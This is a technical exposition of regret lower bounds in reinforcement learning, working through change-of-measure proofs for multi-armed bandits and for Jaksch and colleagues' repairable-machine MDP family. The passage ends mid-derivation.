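# Regret lower bounds in reinforcement learning: proofs by change of measure on hard families of Markov decision processes

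## Regret and what a lower bound claims

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment it has no description of. It takes actions, observes what happens, collects rewards, and has to work out from that record which actions are worth repeating. Its regret is how much less total reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret stays below some formula on every environment of a given kind. A lower bound shows that every algorithm must have at least a certain amount of regret on some environment of that kind. For many kinds of environment, this amount is a constant times the square root of the time played.

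### A machine that breaks down

Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has S states and A actions. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action; it then receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state at random. The probabilities of that move depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. (In some models they also depend on the stage, meaning how many steps into the episode the agent is.)

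Suppose a machine is either running or broken. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step the machine is running and 0 for each step it is broken. A running machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, whatever the agent does. When the machine is broken, the agent can patch it or overhaul it. A patch gets it running by the next step with probability 0.1, and an overhaul does so with probability 0.2.

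A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Always overhaul" is the best policy here, and anyone who knew the two success rates would choose it, but the agent doesn't know them. So a learning algorithm maps the whole history of states, actions and rewards, not just the current state, to the next action or to a probability distribution over actions. "Overhaul until it has failed eight times in a row, then patch" is a learning algorithm, though a poor one. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses this definition, as does *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020), under the name "history-dependent policy". A lower bound for all such algorithms holds however much memory or computing time they use, because the definition limits neither.

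### Two ways to keep score

In the episodic setting the agent acts for H steps, the environment resets, and the agent starts again. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual protocol: before episode k the agent settles on a policy π_k using what the earlier episodes showed, then follows it to the end of the episode. Write V(π, s) for the expected total reward of policy π over an episode that starts in state s, and V*(s) for the best value any policy achieves from there. If episode k starts in state s_k, the regret over K episodes is

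Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V*(s_k) − V(π_k, s_k) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Suppose each episode lasts three steps and starts with the machine broken. Overhauling earns 0.54 in expectation and patching earns 0.28. An agent that always patches therefore loses 0.26 per episode, or 26 over a hundred episodes.

The other setting has no reset. The agent acts for T steps in one unbroken run, and the yardstick is the optimal average reward ρ*, the highest long-run reward per step that any policy can sustain. With r_t for the reward at step t,

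Regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T).

With constant overhauling, the machine runs 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3 of the time, so ρ* = 2/3. With constant patching, it runs half the time, so the loss is 1/6 per step. Lower bounds usually concern expected regret, averaged over the randomness in the environment and any randomness in the algorithm.

In both settings, the main question is how fast regret grows with T. If regret is proportional to T, the agent's average loss per step stays constant, while if it is proportional to √T, the average loss falls like 1/√T.

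### Diameter and bias span

In an unbroken run the agent has to live with wherever its actions take it, and two quantities measure how bad that can be.

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter, D. For each ordered pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these average times. The machine takes 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average to get from broken to running under the fastest policy. It takes 10 steps on average to get from running to broken, and no policy can shorten this, so D = 10.

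The bias span is about reward. Let an optimal agent start with the machine broken and compare its expected total with T·ρ*: in the long run it falls about 2.2 behind. Start it with the machine running and it ends up about 1.1 ahead. These two numbers are the biases of the two states, and the span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias, here 10/3. One can get it without simulating anything from the Poisson equation, which Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, use to tie together bias h, average reward and transitions. For the running state it reads

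h(running) + 2/3 = 1 + 0.9·h(running) + 0.1·h(broken),

and solving for the difference gives 10/3.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter, because an agent in the worse state could always travel to the better one first, which takes at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 per step. The span can be far smaller than the diameter. For a sturdier machine that breaks with probability 0.001 at each step, the span is just under 5 but D = 1,000, because the diameter includes the trip from running to broken, which a sensible agent would avoid. This difference matters when reading the literature, which contains bounds in both quantities.

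An unbroken run needs a finite diameter D because otherwise a single mistake can be permanent. Suppose the first step offers two unlabelled switches, one that starts the machine for good and one that wrecks it for good. The two possible environments differ only in which switch does which, and the agent has no history to go on. In at least one of the two, the algorithm throws the wrecking switch with probability one half or more, so its expected regret there is about T/2 or more, and nothing it learns afterwards helps. With a finite diameter, the agent can recover from any mistake in at most about D steps.

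The agent does not strictly need a finite diameter. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies weakly communicating MDPs, in which the agent may leave some states forever provided that it can always travel among the others. For example, a machine that never breaks again once it is running has an infinite diameter but a span of 5. In the episodic setting, the episode length H plays roughly the role that D plays without resets. Domingues and colleagues point out that an agent that returns to the same starting state every H steps can travel between any two reachable states in at most 2H steps on average.

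### Why exploring costs anything

The span also sets the price of a single wrong action. Patching instead of overhauling lowers the chance of recovery by 0.1, and having the machine running is worth 10/3 more than having it broken, so each patch costs 1/3 on average. Boone and Zhang give the general formula, the Bellman gap: the cost of action a in state s is

h(s) + ρ* − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a)·h(s′), summed over next states s′.

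Expected regret is the expected sum of these losses over all the agent's actions, plus a correction no larger than the span. An agent that always patches has a broken machine half the time and loses 1/3 on each of those steps, for an average loss of 1/6 per step, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

An agent that never patched would incur none of this regret, but the only way to find out how well patching works is to patch. Consider an agent that tries each repair once, then permanently chooses patching if only the patch worked and overhauling otherwise. It settles on patching with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so its expected regret grows indefinitely by about 0.013 per step, reaching some 13,000 over a million steps. An agent that alternates between the two repairs forever learns how well each works but never uses that knowledge. Good algorithms fall between these two, and the regret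 they incur from testing is the part that no algorithm can avoid.

The agent incurs regret because it must learn while it is being evaluated. Chen and colleagues contrast this with learning from a simulator, where the agent may sample any action in any state and a bad choice only uses up a sample. Jamieson, in *Online Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related contrast with the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion, which evaluates only the policy the agent returns at the end and does not penalize bad choices made along the way. The two measures are closely related, since a policy drawn uniformly at random from the K policies the agent played has an expected shortfall exactly equal to the expected regret divided by K.

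The square-root bounds come from noise. Jamieson's combination lock looks hard for a different reason. Each of its H stages has one correct action out of A, and the agent gets a reward only if it chooses correctly at every stage. Random play needs on the order of A^H episodes to see a single reward, which is over a million for A = 2 and H = 20. But the transitions are deterministic, so an agent that remembers which actions failed at each stage wastes at most H(A − 1) episodes, or 20 in this case. A single failed repair, by contrast, can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

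### K episodes, T steps

Let K be the number of episodes and T the total number of steps, so that T = KH in the episodic setting. Papers use different conventions here, and the difference is easy to miss. The notation Ω(f) means "at least some positive constant times f", and Õ(f) means "at most a constant times f, ignoring logarithmic factors".

Domingues and colleagues give a regret lower bound of Ω(√(H³SAT)), and Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, give Ω(√(H²SAT)) for the same kind of problem. These are the same bound, because T is the number of episodes in the first and the number of steps in the second. With K episodes of H steps each, T = KH in the second formula, which gives √(H²SA·KH) = √(H³SAK). If T is read the same way in both formulas, they appear to differ by a factor of √H.

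Specialists have confused the two meanings of T. Domingues and colleagues remark that the Q-learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues attains the lower bound, and its guarantee, Õ(√(H³SAT)), does have the same form. But Jin and colleagues use T for the number of steps rather than episodes, so over K episodes their guarantee is Õ(√(H⁴SAK)), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √H. Jin and colleagues report this gap.

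A further trap is that the bound shrinks by √H if the transition probabilities are the same at every stage of the episode:

| Transition probabilities | In episodes | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| May change with the stage | √(H³SAK) | √(H²SAT) |
| Same at every stage | √(H²SAK) | √(HSAT) |

Domingues and colleagues give a lower bound of Ω(√(H²SAT)) for transitions that stay the same throughout an episode, with T counting episodes. Jin and colleagues give the same expression for transitions that can change from step to step, with T counting steps. Notation still varies in newer work. Chen and colleagues write K for the number of episodes, while *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the bound as √(H²SAT) with T counting steps.

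### For every algorithm, some environment

Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound for learning in one unbroken run. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D ≥ 20·log_A S, and any T ≥ DSA, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the algorithm's expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015·√(DSAT).

In the theorem, the algorithm and the numbers are fixed before the MDP is chosen. In the reverse order, the theorem would mean that a single MDP causes large regret for every algorithm. That is false, because for any MDP there is an algorithm that ignores everything it observes and plays that MDP's optimal policy from the first step. "Always overhaul" is such an algorithm for the machine above. It does badly on a machine with the two success rates swapped, and the theorem requires only that each algorithm has some MDP on which it does badly. This kind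 of statement is called a minimax lower bound because it bounds the smallest value, over algorithms, of the largest regret, over MDPs.

Han (2021), in *Min-max vs. max-min techniques*, separates two ways to find an MDP on which a given algorithm has large regret. The more common approach is to fix a family of MDPs before looking at any algorithm, then show that every algorithm has large regret on average over the family. Since the worst case is at least as bad as the average, each algorithm must have large regret on some member of the family, though that member may differ between algorithms. The second approach is to start from the algorithm and build an MDP based on how it behaves. Han recommends the second approach for problems such as sequential experiments, where the data depend on the learner's own choices.

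The bad MDP may also depend on T. Suppose one action is better than the rest by a small amount Δ per step. Telling it apart from the others takes roughly 1/Δ² trials, since the error of an average over n trials shrinks like 1/√n. Each trial of a worse action adds Δ to the regret, so testing adds about 1/Δ in all. An agent that never tests and always takes a worse action has regret Δ·T instead. The smaller of these two regrets is greatest when Δ is about 1/√T, where it equals about √T. For T = 10,000, the hardest gap is therefore about 0.01. With the same gap and a million steps, testing still adds only about 100 to the regret, while in an MDP with a gap of 0.001 it would add about 1,000. On a fixed MDP, good algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically with T, so a √T lower bound does not predict how regret grows over time in any one environment.

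An upper bound reverses the quantifiers: some algorithm keeps regret below a formula for every MDP in the class. Jaksch and colleagues proved an upper bound of Õ(DS√(AT)) for their algorithm UCRL2, which plans for the most favourable MDP consistent with the data. The minimax regret therefore had to lie between √(DSAT) and DS√(AT), a factor of √(DS) apart, but the two bounds alone did not determine which was loose. Once an upper bound for any one algorithm matches the lower bound, no algorithm can have better worst-case regret and no stronger lower bound can be true, apart from constants and logarithms.

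For episodes with stage-dependent transitions, the UCB-VI algorithm matches the lower bound √(SAH³K) once K exceeds roughly S³AH³, as Chen and colleagues recount. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 40 million episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, then proved an upper bound of min{√(SAH³K), HK}, up to logarithmic factors, for every K ≥ 1. The HK term applies because an agent can lose at most H per episode. It is the smaller of the two terms until K reaches SAH, which is 1,000 episodes in the same example.

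For runs without resets, the equivalent target is √(sp·SAT), where sp is the bias span. Boone and Zhang gave the first computationally feasible algorithm that reaches it, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the span in advance. Zamir and colleagues calculate that its guarantee becomes optimal only when T exceeds sp¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰, which is about 2 × 10²³ steps for the two-state machine. They reduced this threshold to sp·S³A, or about 53 steps before constants and logarithms, for an agent that does know the span in advance.

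Constants can matter a lot in practice. For S = A = 10, D = 20 and a million steps, the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues guarantees an MDP with expected regret of at least 671, less than a thousandth of a unit per step. Their upper bound for UCRL2, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 88 million, although an agent can lose at most one million. The upper bound drops below the trivial limit of one unit per step only after about twelve billion steps.

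## The method on a bandit with one better arm

An MDP with one state leaves the agent nothing to do but choose among its A actions, T times over. Each choice brings a random reward and has no effect on what comes next. This is the multi-armed bandit, after an old name for the slot machine, and its actions go by the name of arms. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that for every algorithm, every A ≥ 2 and every T, there is a bandit with payoffs of 0 and 1 on which the algorithm's expected regret is at least

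(1/20)·min{√(AT), T}.

The proofs of the lower bounds for larger MDPs reuse nearly every step of this proof, so we state the tools below in a form that also covers MDPs.

### The family and the reference

The hard family has A members. In bandit j, arm j pays 1 with probability ½ + ε, and every other arm pays 1 with probability ½. Each pull of an ordinary arm therefore costs ε. Write N_j for the number of times the agent pulls arm j, and E_j for expectations when the algorithm runs in bandit j. Then

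regret in bandit j = ε·(T − E_j[N_j]).

A lower bound on regret therefore follows from an upper bound on E_j[N_j], the expected number of times the agent pulls arm j when arm j is the better one.

The word "uniform" has two meanings in this proof. The reference measure P_unif is the distribution of runs when every arm pays by a fair coin. Rewards are then uniform on {0, 1}, and no algorithm has any regret because all arms are equally good. "Uniform" also describes how the bandit is chosen, since the special arm is drawn uniformly at random from the A arms before play begins. Auer and colleagues write P_* for the resulting distribution of runs, which is the average of P_1, …, P_A. Under P_* there is always a better arm, but the agent doesn't know which.

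Neither meaning requires the agent to spread its pulls uniformly. If an agent always pulls arm 3, then N_3 = T under P_unif and every other count is zero. The agent has no regret in bandit 3 and regret εT in each of the other A − 1 bandits, which averages to εT(1 − 1/A).

That average is the same for any agent whose observations don't depend on which arm is special. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) calls it the regret of an uninformed agent, for which the special arm still has the higher mean reward but feedback from that arm comes from the ordinary coin. Since the special arm is chosen at random, independently of the agent's actions, the agent pulls it T/A times on average and loses ε on every other pull. The remaining step is to show that, for small enough ε, real feedback reduces this regret by only a limited amount.

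### How much a run reveals

KL divergence measures how well data from one distribution P distinguish it from another distribution Q. It is the expected log-likelihood ratio

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over outcomes x,

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is infinite if P can produce an outcome that Q cannot, since a single sighting of that outcome settles the matter. It isn't symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters, and later the proof depends on getting that order right.

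For two coins with success probabilities p and q the formula becomes

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The KL divergence between a fair coin and one with probability ½ + ε is −½·ln(1 − 4ε²), or about 2ε² when ε is small. Domingues and colleagues use the simpler upper bound 4ε², valid for ε up to ¼. A flip of a fair coin gives on average about 0.02 nats of evidence against a bias of 0.6, and about 0.0002 nats against a bias of 0.51. Each flip is a hundred times less informative when the gap is ten times smaller, which explains the earlier estimate of 1/Δ² trials.

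A run of a learning algorithm is a much bigger object than a coin flip, because each action depends on everything before it. The divergence between two runs is nevertheless simple. Take any two MDPs, M and M′, with the same states and actions, and let the same algorithm act in both. The probability of a particular run in M is the probability of the starting state times, for each step t,

[the algorithm's probability of choosing a_t given the history] × [the environment's probability of r_t and s_{t+1} given s_t and a_t].

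Divide this by the probability of the same run in M′. The algorithm's factors are identical in the two products, however complicated the algorithm, because it sees the same history and follows the same rule. They cancel, along with the starting state. Only the environment's factors survive, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum over steps. Now take the expectation under M. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the expected log ratio for that step is the KL divergence between the two environments' one-step distributions at (s, a). Adding up the steps gives

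KL(P_M, P_M′) = Σ E_M[N(s, a)] · KL(p(· | s, a), p′(· | s, a)), summed over state-action pairs,

where N(s, a) counts the visits to the pair. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, call the bandit case the divergence decomposition. Domingues and colleagues prove the version for episodic MDPs, where each stage has its own visit counts, and their proof allows the agent to decide during the run when to stop. Auer and colleagues reach the bandit case a little differently. A randomised algorithm amounts to a deterministic one picked at random before play, so they treat only deterministic algorithms and add up the divergence one reward at a time.

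In the machine example from the previous section, an overhaul works with probability 0.2. On a reference machine, it works with probability 0.1, the same as a patch. The two machines differ only when the agent overhauls a broken machine, so only those attempts add to the KL divergence, each by kl(0.1, 0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats. The agent has to overhaul about 27 times for the divergence to reach one nat.

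In the bandit the formula has a single term, because the reference and bandit j differ only at arm j:

KL(P_unif, P_j) = E_unif[N_j] · kl(½, ½ + ε).

### From nats to visit counts

The proof needs to convert this divergence into a statement about E_j[N_j]. The conversion takes two standard inequalities.

Data processing is the principle that summarising data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. For any quantity Z between 0 and 1 that one can compute from the run, it gives

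KL(P, Q) ≥ kl(E_P[Z], E_Q[Z]).

To see why, suppose that after the run we flip a coin that lands heads with probability Z. The coin follows the same rule under P and Q, so adding it to the record leaves the divergence unchanged. Discarding everything except the coin can only lower the divergence, and the coin lands heads with probability E_P[Z] under P and E_Q[Z] under Q. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) combine this step with the divergence decomposition into what they call the fundamental inequality for bandits. They usually apply it with Z = N_j/T, so that visit counts appear on both sides.

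Pinsker's inequality then replaces the logarithms by a square: kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)². It is quite accurate for coins near ½. For a fair coin and a bias of 0.6, the left side is 0.0204 and the right side is 0.02. Combining the two inequalities, and rescaling a quantity X between 0 and B to lie between 0 and 1, gives the transfer inequality:

E_Q[X] ≤ E_P[X] + B·√(KL(P, Q)/2).

If the divergence between the reference and the alternative is small, any bounded quantity X that depends on the agent's behavior has nearly the same expected value in both. Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, the added term is at least B, and the inequality gives no more information than X ≤ B.

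### When the divergence is large

For larger divergences there is another tool, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. For any event E that depends on the run, with complement E^c,

P(E) + Q(E^c) ≥ ½·exp(−KL(P, Q)).

We can treat E as the event that a test applied to the run selects Q. Then P(E) is the probability of a false alarm, Q(E^c) is the probability of a miss, and the inequality gives a positive lower bound on their sum however large the divergence is.

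Lattimore and Szepesvári give a short proof. Whatever the event, P(E) + Q(E^c) is at least Σ min(P, Q), summed over runs, since each run contributes either its P-probability or its Q-probability. The product of the smaller and larger of two numbers is the product of the numbers themselves, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ √(PQ))² ≤ Σ min(P, Q) · Σ max(P, Q) ≤ 2·Σ min(P, Q).

The left side is at least exp(−KL(P, Q)), by Jensen's inequality applied to the logarithm, and dividing by 2 finishes the argument.

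Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − √(KL/2) on the same sum of error probabilities. This bound is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber's when the divergence is below about 1.6 nats, but it is useless from 2 nats on. At zero divergence, where no test can do better than guessing, Pinsker gives the correct value of 1, while Bretagnolle–Huber gives only ½. A proof that keeps the divergence at a fraction of a nat, as the bandit proof does, therefore gets a tighter bound from Pinsker.

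Bretagnolle–Huber gives the stronger bound when the agent must be nearly certain. Under this bound, a test that keeps both error probabilities below one in a million needs at least 12.4 nats, or about 62,000 flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.51. The bound from Pinsker never exceeds 2 nats, or about 10,000 flips for the same coins. Logarithmic factors in lower bounds, such as the ln T in the regret on one fixed bandit, come from applying Bretagnolle–Huber to tests with very small error probabilities.

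### The proof

Apply the transfer inequality to the count N_j, which lies between 0 and T, with P_unif as the reference and P_j as the alternative. The divergence between them is at most 4ε²·E_unif[N_j], so

E_j[N_j] ≤ E_unif[N_j] + T·ε·√(2·E_unif[N_j]).

This inequality bounds how often the agent pulls the better arm in terms of how often it pulls the same arm when all arms are equally good. The right side may be large for a particular j. For example, an agent that always pulls arm 3 has E_unif[N_3] = T, so the inequality gives no useful bound for bandit 3. No useful bound is possible there because that agent has no regret on bandit 3.

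The way out is to average over j. Under the reference, the agent makes exactly T pulls, so E_unif[N_1] + … + E_unif[N_A] = T and the average arm gets T/A of them. The square roots average to at most √(T/A), because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. Hence

average of E_j[N_j] over j ≤ T/A + T·ε·√(2T/A).

Putting this into the regret formula gives the central bound:

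average regret over the family ≥ εT·(1 − 1/A − ε·√(2T/A)).

The algorithm's worst-case regret over the family is at least as large as its average regret. The Assouad and Fano methods are more general ways to handle many alternatives at once, but a plain average is enough here.

The first factor, εT, is what an agent would lose by never pulling the special arm. The bracket is the share of that loss which the proof can guarantee. The uninformed agent already avoids the share 1/A by luck, and the last term is an allowance for what the agent learns. Raising ε increases the stake and shrinks the guaranteed share. The product is largest at

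ε = (1 − 1/A)/(2√2) · √(A/T), where it equals (1 − 1/A)²/(4√2) · √(AT).

For T ≥ 2A this ε is at most ¼, so the divergence bound applies. The constant in front of √(AT) is about 1/23 for two arms and rises towards 1/5.7 as the number of arms grows.

Auer and colleagues instead choose ε = ¼·min{√(A/T), 1}, which also covers runs too short for the agent to try every arm. In those runs ε is ¼ and the regret is proportional to T, which is why their theorem contains a minimum. Osband and Van Roy start from ordinary arms that give a reward with probability ¼ and obtain the bound √(AT)/24.

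Their version also covers rare rewards. If the ordinary arms give a reward with a small probability δ, the divergence for one pull is at most ε²/δ, an estimate that Osband and Van Roy take from Jaksch and colleagues, and the regret bound becomes √(δAT)/12. A gap of 0.01 is much easier to detect when rewards are rare: each pull gives about 0.003 nats for telling a probability of 0.01 from 0.02, some sixteen times as much as for telling 0.50 from 0.51. This makes the bandit problem easier. In an MDP, δ is often the probability of a rare move between states that affects rewards for many steps, so it changes both how easily the gap is detected and how much reward the gap is worth.

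Auer and colleagues state their theorem for a harder setting, in which an adversary fixes every reward in advance and regret is measured against the arm with the largest total reward. The same proof applies, because the adversary can generate the rewards by flipping the coins above, and the best arm in hindsight collects at least as much on average as the special arm.

### Ten arms and ten thousand pulls

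Let A = 10 and T = 10,000, so √(AT) is about 316. Under the reference, the average arm gets 1,000 pulls. The best ε is 0.9/(2√2) × √0.001, or about 0.01, and the regret is at least about 45.

The table shows the calculation at this gap and at gaps ten times smaller and larger, using 4ε² as the divergence per pull. The fourth column is the transferred upper bound on pulls of the special arm, averaged over the ten bandits.

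| ε | Most the agent can lose, εT | Divergence at 1,000 pulls | Pulls of the special arm, at most | Regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.004 nats | 1,447 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.4 nats | 5,472 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 40 nats | 45,721 | no bound |

With ε = 0.001, the agent has almost no chance of finding the special arm, and the proof gives a lower bound of nearly the full regret of an uninformed agent. But that regret is small, since missing the special arm ten thousand times adds only 10.

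With ε = 0.1, the potential regret is large, but the arms are too easy to tell apart. The transferred upper bound on pulls of the special arm is 45,721, which exceeds the 10,000 pulls available, and the formula for the regret gives a negative value. Using the exact divergence instead of the rounded-up one would not fix this, since it is still about 20 nats.

The method gives no positive lower bound on regret at ε = 0.1, but this does not mean the bandit is easy. An agent that pulls each arm 500 times and then commits to the arm with the highest average reward picks the special arm with probability above 99 per cent. Its 4,500 pulls of the other nine arms still add 450 to its regret, ten times the lower bound that the proof gives at ε = 0.01.

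The bound of 45 can be tightened. Using the exact divergence, which is close to 2ε² per pull, instead of 4ε² moves the best gap to 0.014 and raises the bound to about 64. Solving the data-processing inequality numerically instead of applying Pinsker's inequality then raises it to about 68. Neither change affects the dependence on A and T. At the original gap of ε = 0.01, no proof could give a bound above 90, because an agent that ignores its rewards and pulls arms at random loses only that much, so 45 is already half of the most that could be proved there.

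### Why the reference does the counting

The proof breaks down if it starts from KL(P_j, P_unif), even though the transfer inequality holds with the two distributions in either order. The divergence decomposition would then give E_j[N_j]·kl(½ + ε, ½). The one-step divergence hardly changes, but the visits are now counted in the bandit where arm j is special.

One problem is that the argument is circular, because E_j[N_j] is the quantity we want to bound. A worse problem is that the expected counts no longer have to sum to T. E_unif[N_1], …, E_unif[N_A] must sum to T because they describe one agent in one environment. But E_1[N_1], …, E_A[N_A] describe the agent in A different environments, and a good agent ends up pulling the special arm most of the time in each, so their sum can come close to AT.

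In advance, we can only guarantee that E_j[N_j] is at most T. Using this bound changes the allowance for learning from ε·√(2T/A) in the proof above to ε·√(2T). The best gap and the regret bound both shrink by a factor of √A. With ten arms and ten thousand pulls, the regret bound drops from 45 to about 14, and the loss grows with the number of arms. The proof would still show that regret grows like √T, but the bound would no longer depend on the number of arms.

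Counting pulls under the reference keeps the dependence on A because the reference gives the agent no reason to prefer any arm. The agent's T pulls are spread over A arms, so its evidence about a typical arm comes from T/A pulls.

Suppose the agent could see the reward of every arm after each step. Each step would be informative about arm j whether or not the agent pulled it, so the divergence would grow with T rather than with E_unif[N_j]. Auer and colleagues note that earlier results for this kind of feedback lead to a bound of order √(T·ln A). For a thousand arms and a million pulls, √(T·ln A) is about 2,600 and √(AT) is about 31,600. Most of the added regret from having many arms comes from seeing only the reward of the arm the agent pulls.

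### Choosing the bad bandit after seeing the algorithm

The other approach Han describes starts from the algorithm and needs only two bandits. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is the natural tool for it. Lattimore and Szepesvári carry out this approach for arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1, where the divergence between two arms whose means differ by x is x²/2.

Start with a bandit in which arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0. Run the algorithm there and find the arm i, among the others, with the fewest expected pulls. By simple counting it gets at most T/(A − 1). Now build a second bandit that is identical except that arm i has mean 2Δ, which makes it the best arm. Consider the event that the agent pulls arm 1 at most T/2 times. In the first bandit this event costs at least ΔT/2. In the second bandit its complement costs at least ΔT/2, because each pull of arm 1 there loses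 Δ. Adding the two regrets and applying Bretagnolle–Huber gives

sum of the two regrets ≥ (ΔT/4)·exp(−KL).

The two bandits differ only at arm i, where the means are 2Δ apart, so the divergence is at most 2Δ² × T/(A − 1). Setting Δ = ½·√((A − 1)/T) makes the divergence at most half a nat, and the larger of the two regrets is then at least √((A − 1)T)/27. For ten arms and ten thousand pulls, this lower bound is about 11.

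Here too, the proof counts visits to arm i in the environment where that arm is not the best. The first bandit plays the role of P_unif, although it has a best arm of its own, and an agent that plays it well rarely pulls arm i. The smaller constant is due partly to the method and partly to the noise model, since the Gaussian has variance 1 and a coin has variance at most ¼. The result also differs slightly from that of the averaging proof, because it identifies a pair of bandits for a given algorithm and shows that the algorithm must have high regret on at least one of them.

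### Whether √(AT) is the right answer

Auer and colleagues proved that their algorithm Exp3 has expected regret of at most 2.63·√(AT·ln A) when T is known in advance. In the running example this upper bound is about 1,260, while the lower bound is in the tens. They left open whether the factor √(ln A) between the two bounds could be removed. For bandits with random rewards, Lattimore and Szepesvári present an algorithm, MOSS, whose worst-case regret is at most a constant times √(AT) for gaps of at most 1 and T at least A. The lower bound therefore has the correct dependence on both A and T.

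The square root in the bound does depend on the noise. The proof with coins and the two-bandit version with Gaussians both require only that the divergence shrink like the square of the gap. Lattimore and Szepesvári show by a Taylor expansion that this holds for smooth families of reward distributions in general. The constant multiplying the squared gap is half the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a distribution responds to a small change in its parameter.

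The method fails for some noise distributions, and Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example. Suppose an arm with mean μ gives a reward of μ + 1 or μ − 1 with equal probability. Its rewards have variance 1, like those of a unit-variance Gaussian arm, but the agent knows μ exactly once it has seen both values, because μ is their midpoint. This takes three pulls on average. If the means lie between 0 and 1, an agent can learn the means of all A arms and then always pull the best one, with expected regret of at most 3A however long the run. The divergence between two such arms with slightly different means is infinite, because each produces values that the other never does, so the change-of-measure argument gives no useful bound.

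## The two-state MDP and the diameter

A wrong choice in an MDP, unlike in a bandit, can reduce the agent's reward for many steps. Theorem 5 of Jaksch and colleagues proves a √(DSAT) lower bound using a family of MDPs in which every wrong choice slightly prolongs the agent's stay in a bad state. The proof reuses the bandit argument from the previous section almost unchanged, then relates the agent's choices to the time it spends in a good state, and that time to reward.

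### One machine, many repairs

The family is built on the repairable machine from the first section, with new parameters. A running machine breaks with probability δ = 4/D per step, whatever the agent does. When it is broken, the agent chooses among A′ = ⌊(A − 1)/2⌋ repairs. Every repair works with probability δ except the special one, which works with probability δ + ε. The rewards are still 1 for a running machine and 0 for a broken one, so the agent only has to learn which repair is special.

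Ordinary repairs take 1/δ steps on average to get the machine running, and a running machine breaks down after 1/δ steps on average. This time is the diameter of the two-state MDP, which Jaksch and colleagues write as D′ and which equals D/4. An agent that uses only ordinary repairs therefore keeps the machine running half the time. An agent that always uses the special repair keeps it running for a fraction (δ + ε)/(2δ + ε) of the time, which is the optimal average reward ρ*.

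### Copies joined in a tree

With one pair of states, the agent has only about A/2 repairs to search through, but the bound must also grow with S. The construction therefore uses k = ⌊S/2⌋ copies of the two states, and only one copy contains the special repair. Each copy is like a workshop with its own A′ repairs, and the machine is in one workshop at a time. All but one of the kA′ repairs are equally good.

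To let the agent move between workshops, every state has A′ + 1 further actions. When the machine is broken, these actions move the agent along a tree of workshops, where one action leads to the parent workshop and the others lead to the children. A move always succeeds, takes one step and gives no reward. When the machine is running, the extra actions keep it running but give reward 0 for that step. If they gave reward 1, an agent could earn it at every step by repeating one of them, since the machine would never break down.

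The longest trip goes from a running machine in one workshop to a running machine in a distant one. The agent waits for a breakdown, carries the machine up the tree and down again, and then repairs it, which takes at most 2(D/4 + ⌈log_A′ k⌉) steps on average. The theorem's condition D ≥ 20·log_A S keeps the climb short enough that the diameter stays below D. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent with A actions can't reach many states quickly. Jaksch and colleagues prove that every MDP with S states and A actions has a diameter of at least log_A S − 3.

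The construction also needs δ ≤ 1/3. If δ is larger, D is below 12 and the theorem's conditions imply A > 2S. Jaksch and colleagues then use S − 1 actions to link every pair of states directly and the remaining actions as a bandit in each state. This gives regret of order √(SAT), which is enough because D is bounded by a constant.

The tree is awkward to analyse, so the proof merges all the workshops into one that offers all kA′ repairs. Merging can only make learning easier, because any algorithm written for the tree can also run on the merged MDP. Whenever the algorithm would carry the machine to another workshop, it simulates the move without spending a step. It then makes the same repairs, sees the same results and collects the same reward in fewer steps. The optimal average reward is the same in both MDPs, since an agent that knows the tree MDP moves to the right workshop once and stays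 there. A lower bound on regret for the merged MDP therefore holds for the tree too.

### From reward to attempts

Suppose the machine starts broken. Let N_run and N_broken be the numbers of steps the machine spends running and broken, and let N_a be the number of times the agent tries repair a. We write E_a for expectations when repair a is the special one, and E_unif for expectations in the reference MDP, where every repair works with probability δ.

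The agent's total reward is N_run. Repairs succeed δ·N_broken + ε·N_a times on average, and each success starts a spell of running that lasts at most D′ steps on average. Since D′·δ = 1,

E_a[N_run] ≤ E_a[N_broken] + εD′·E_a[N_a].

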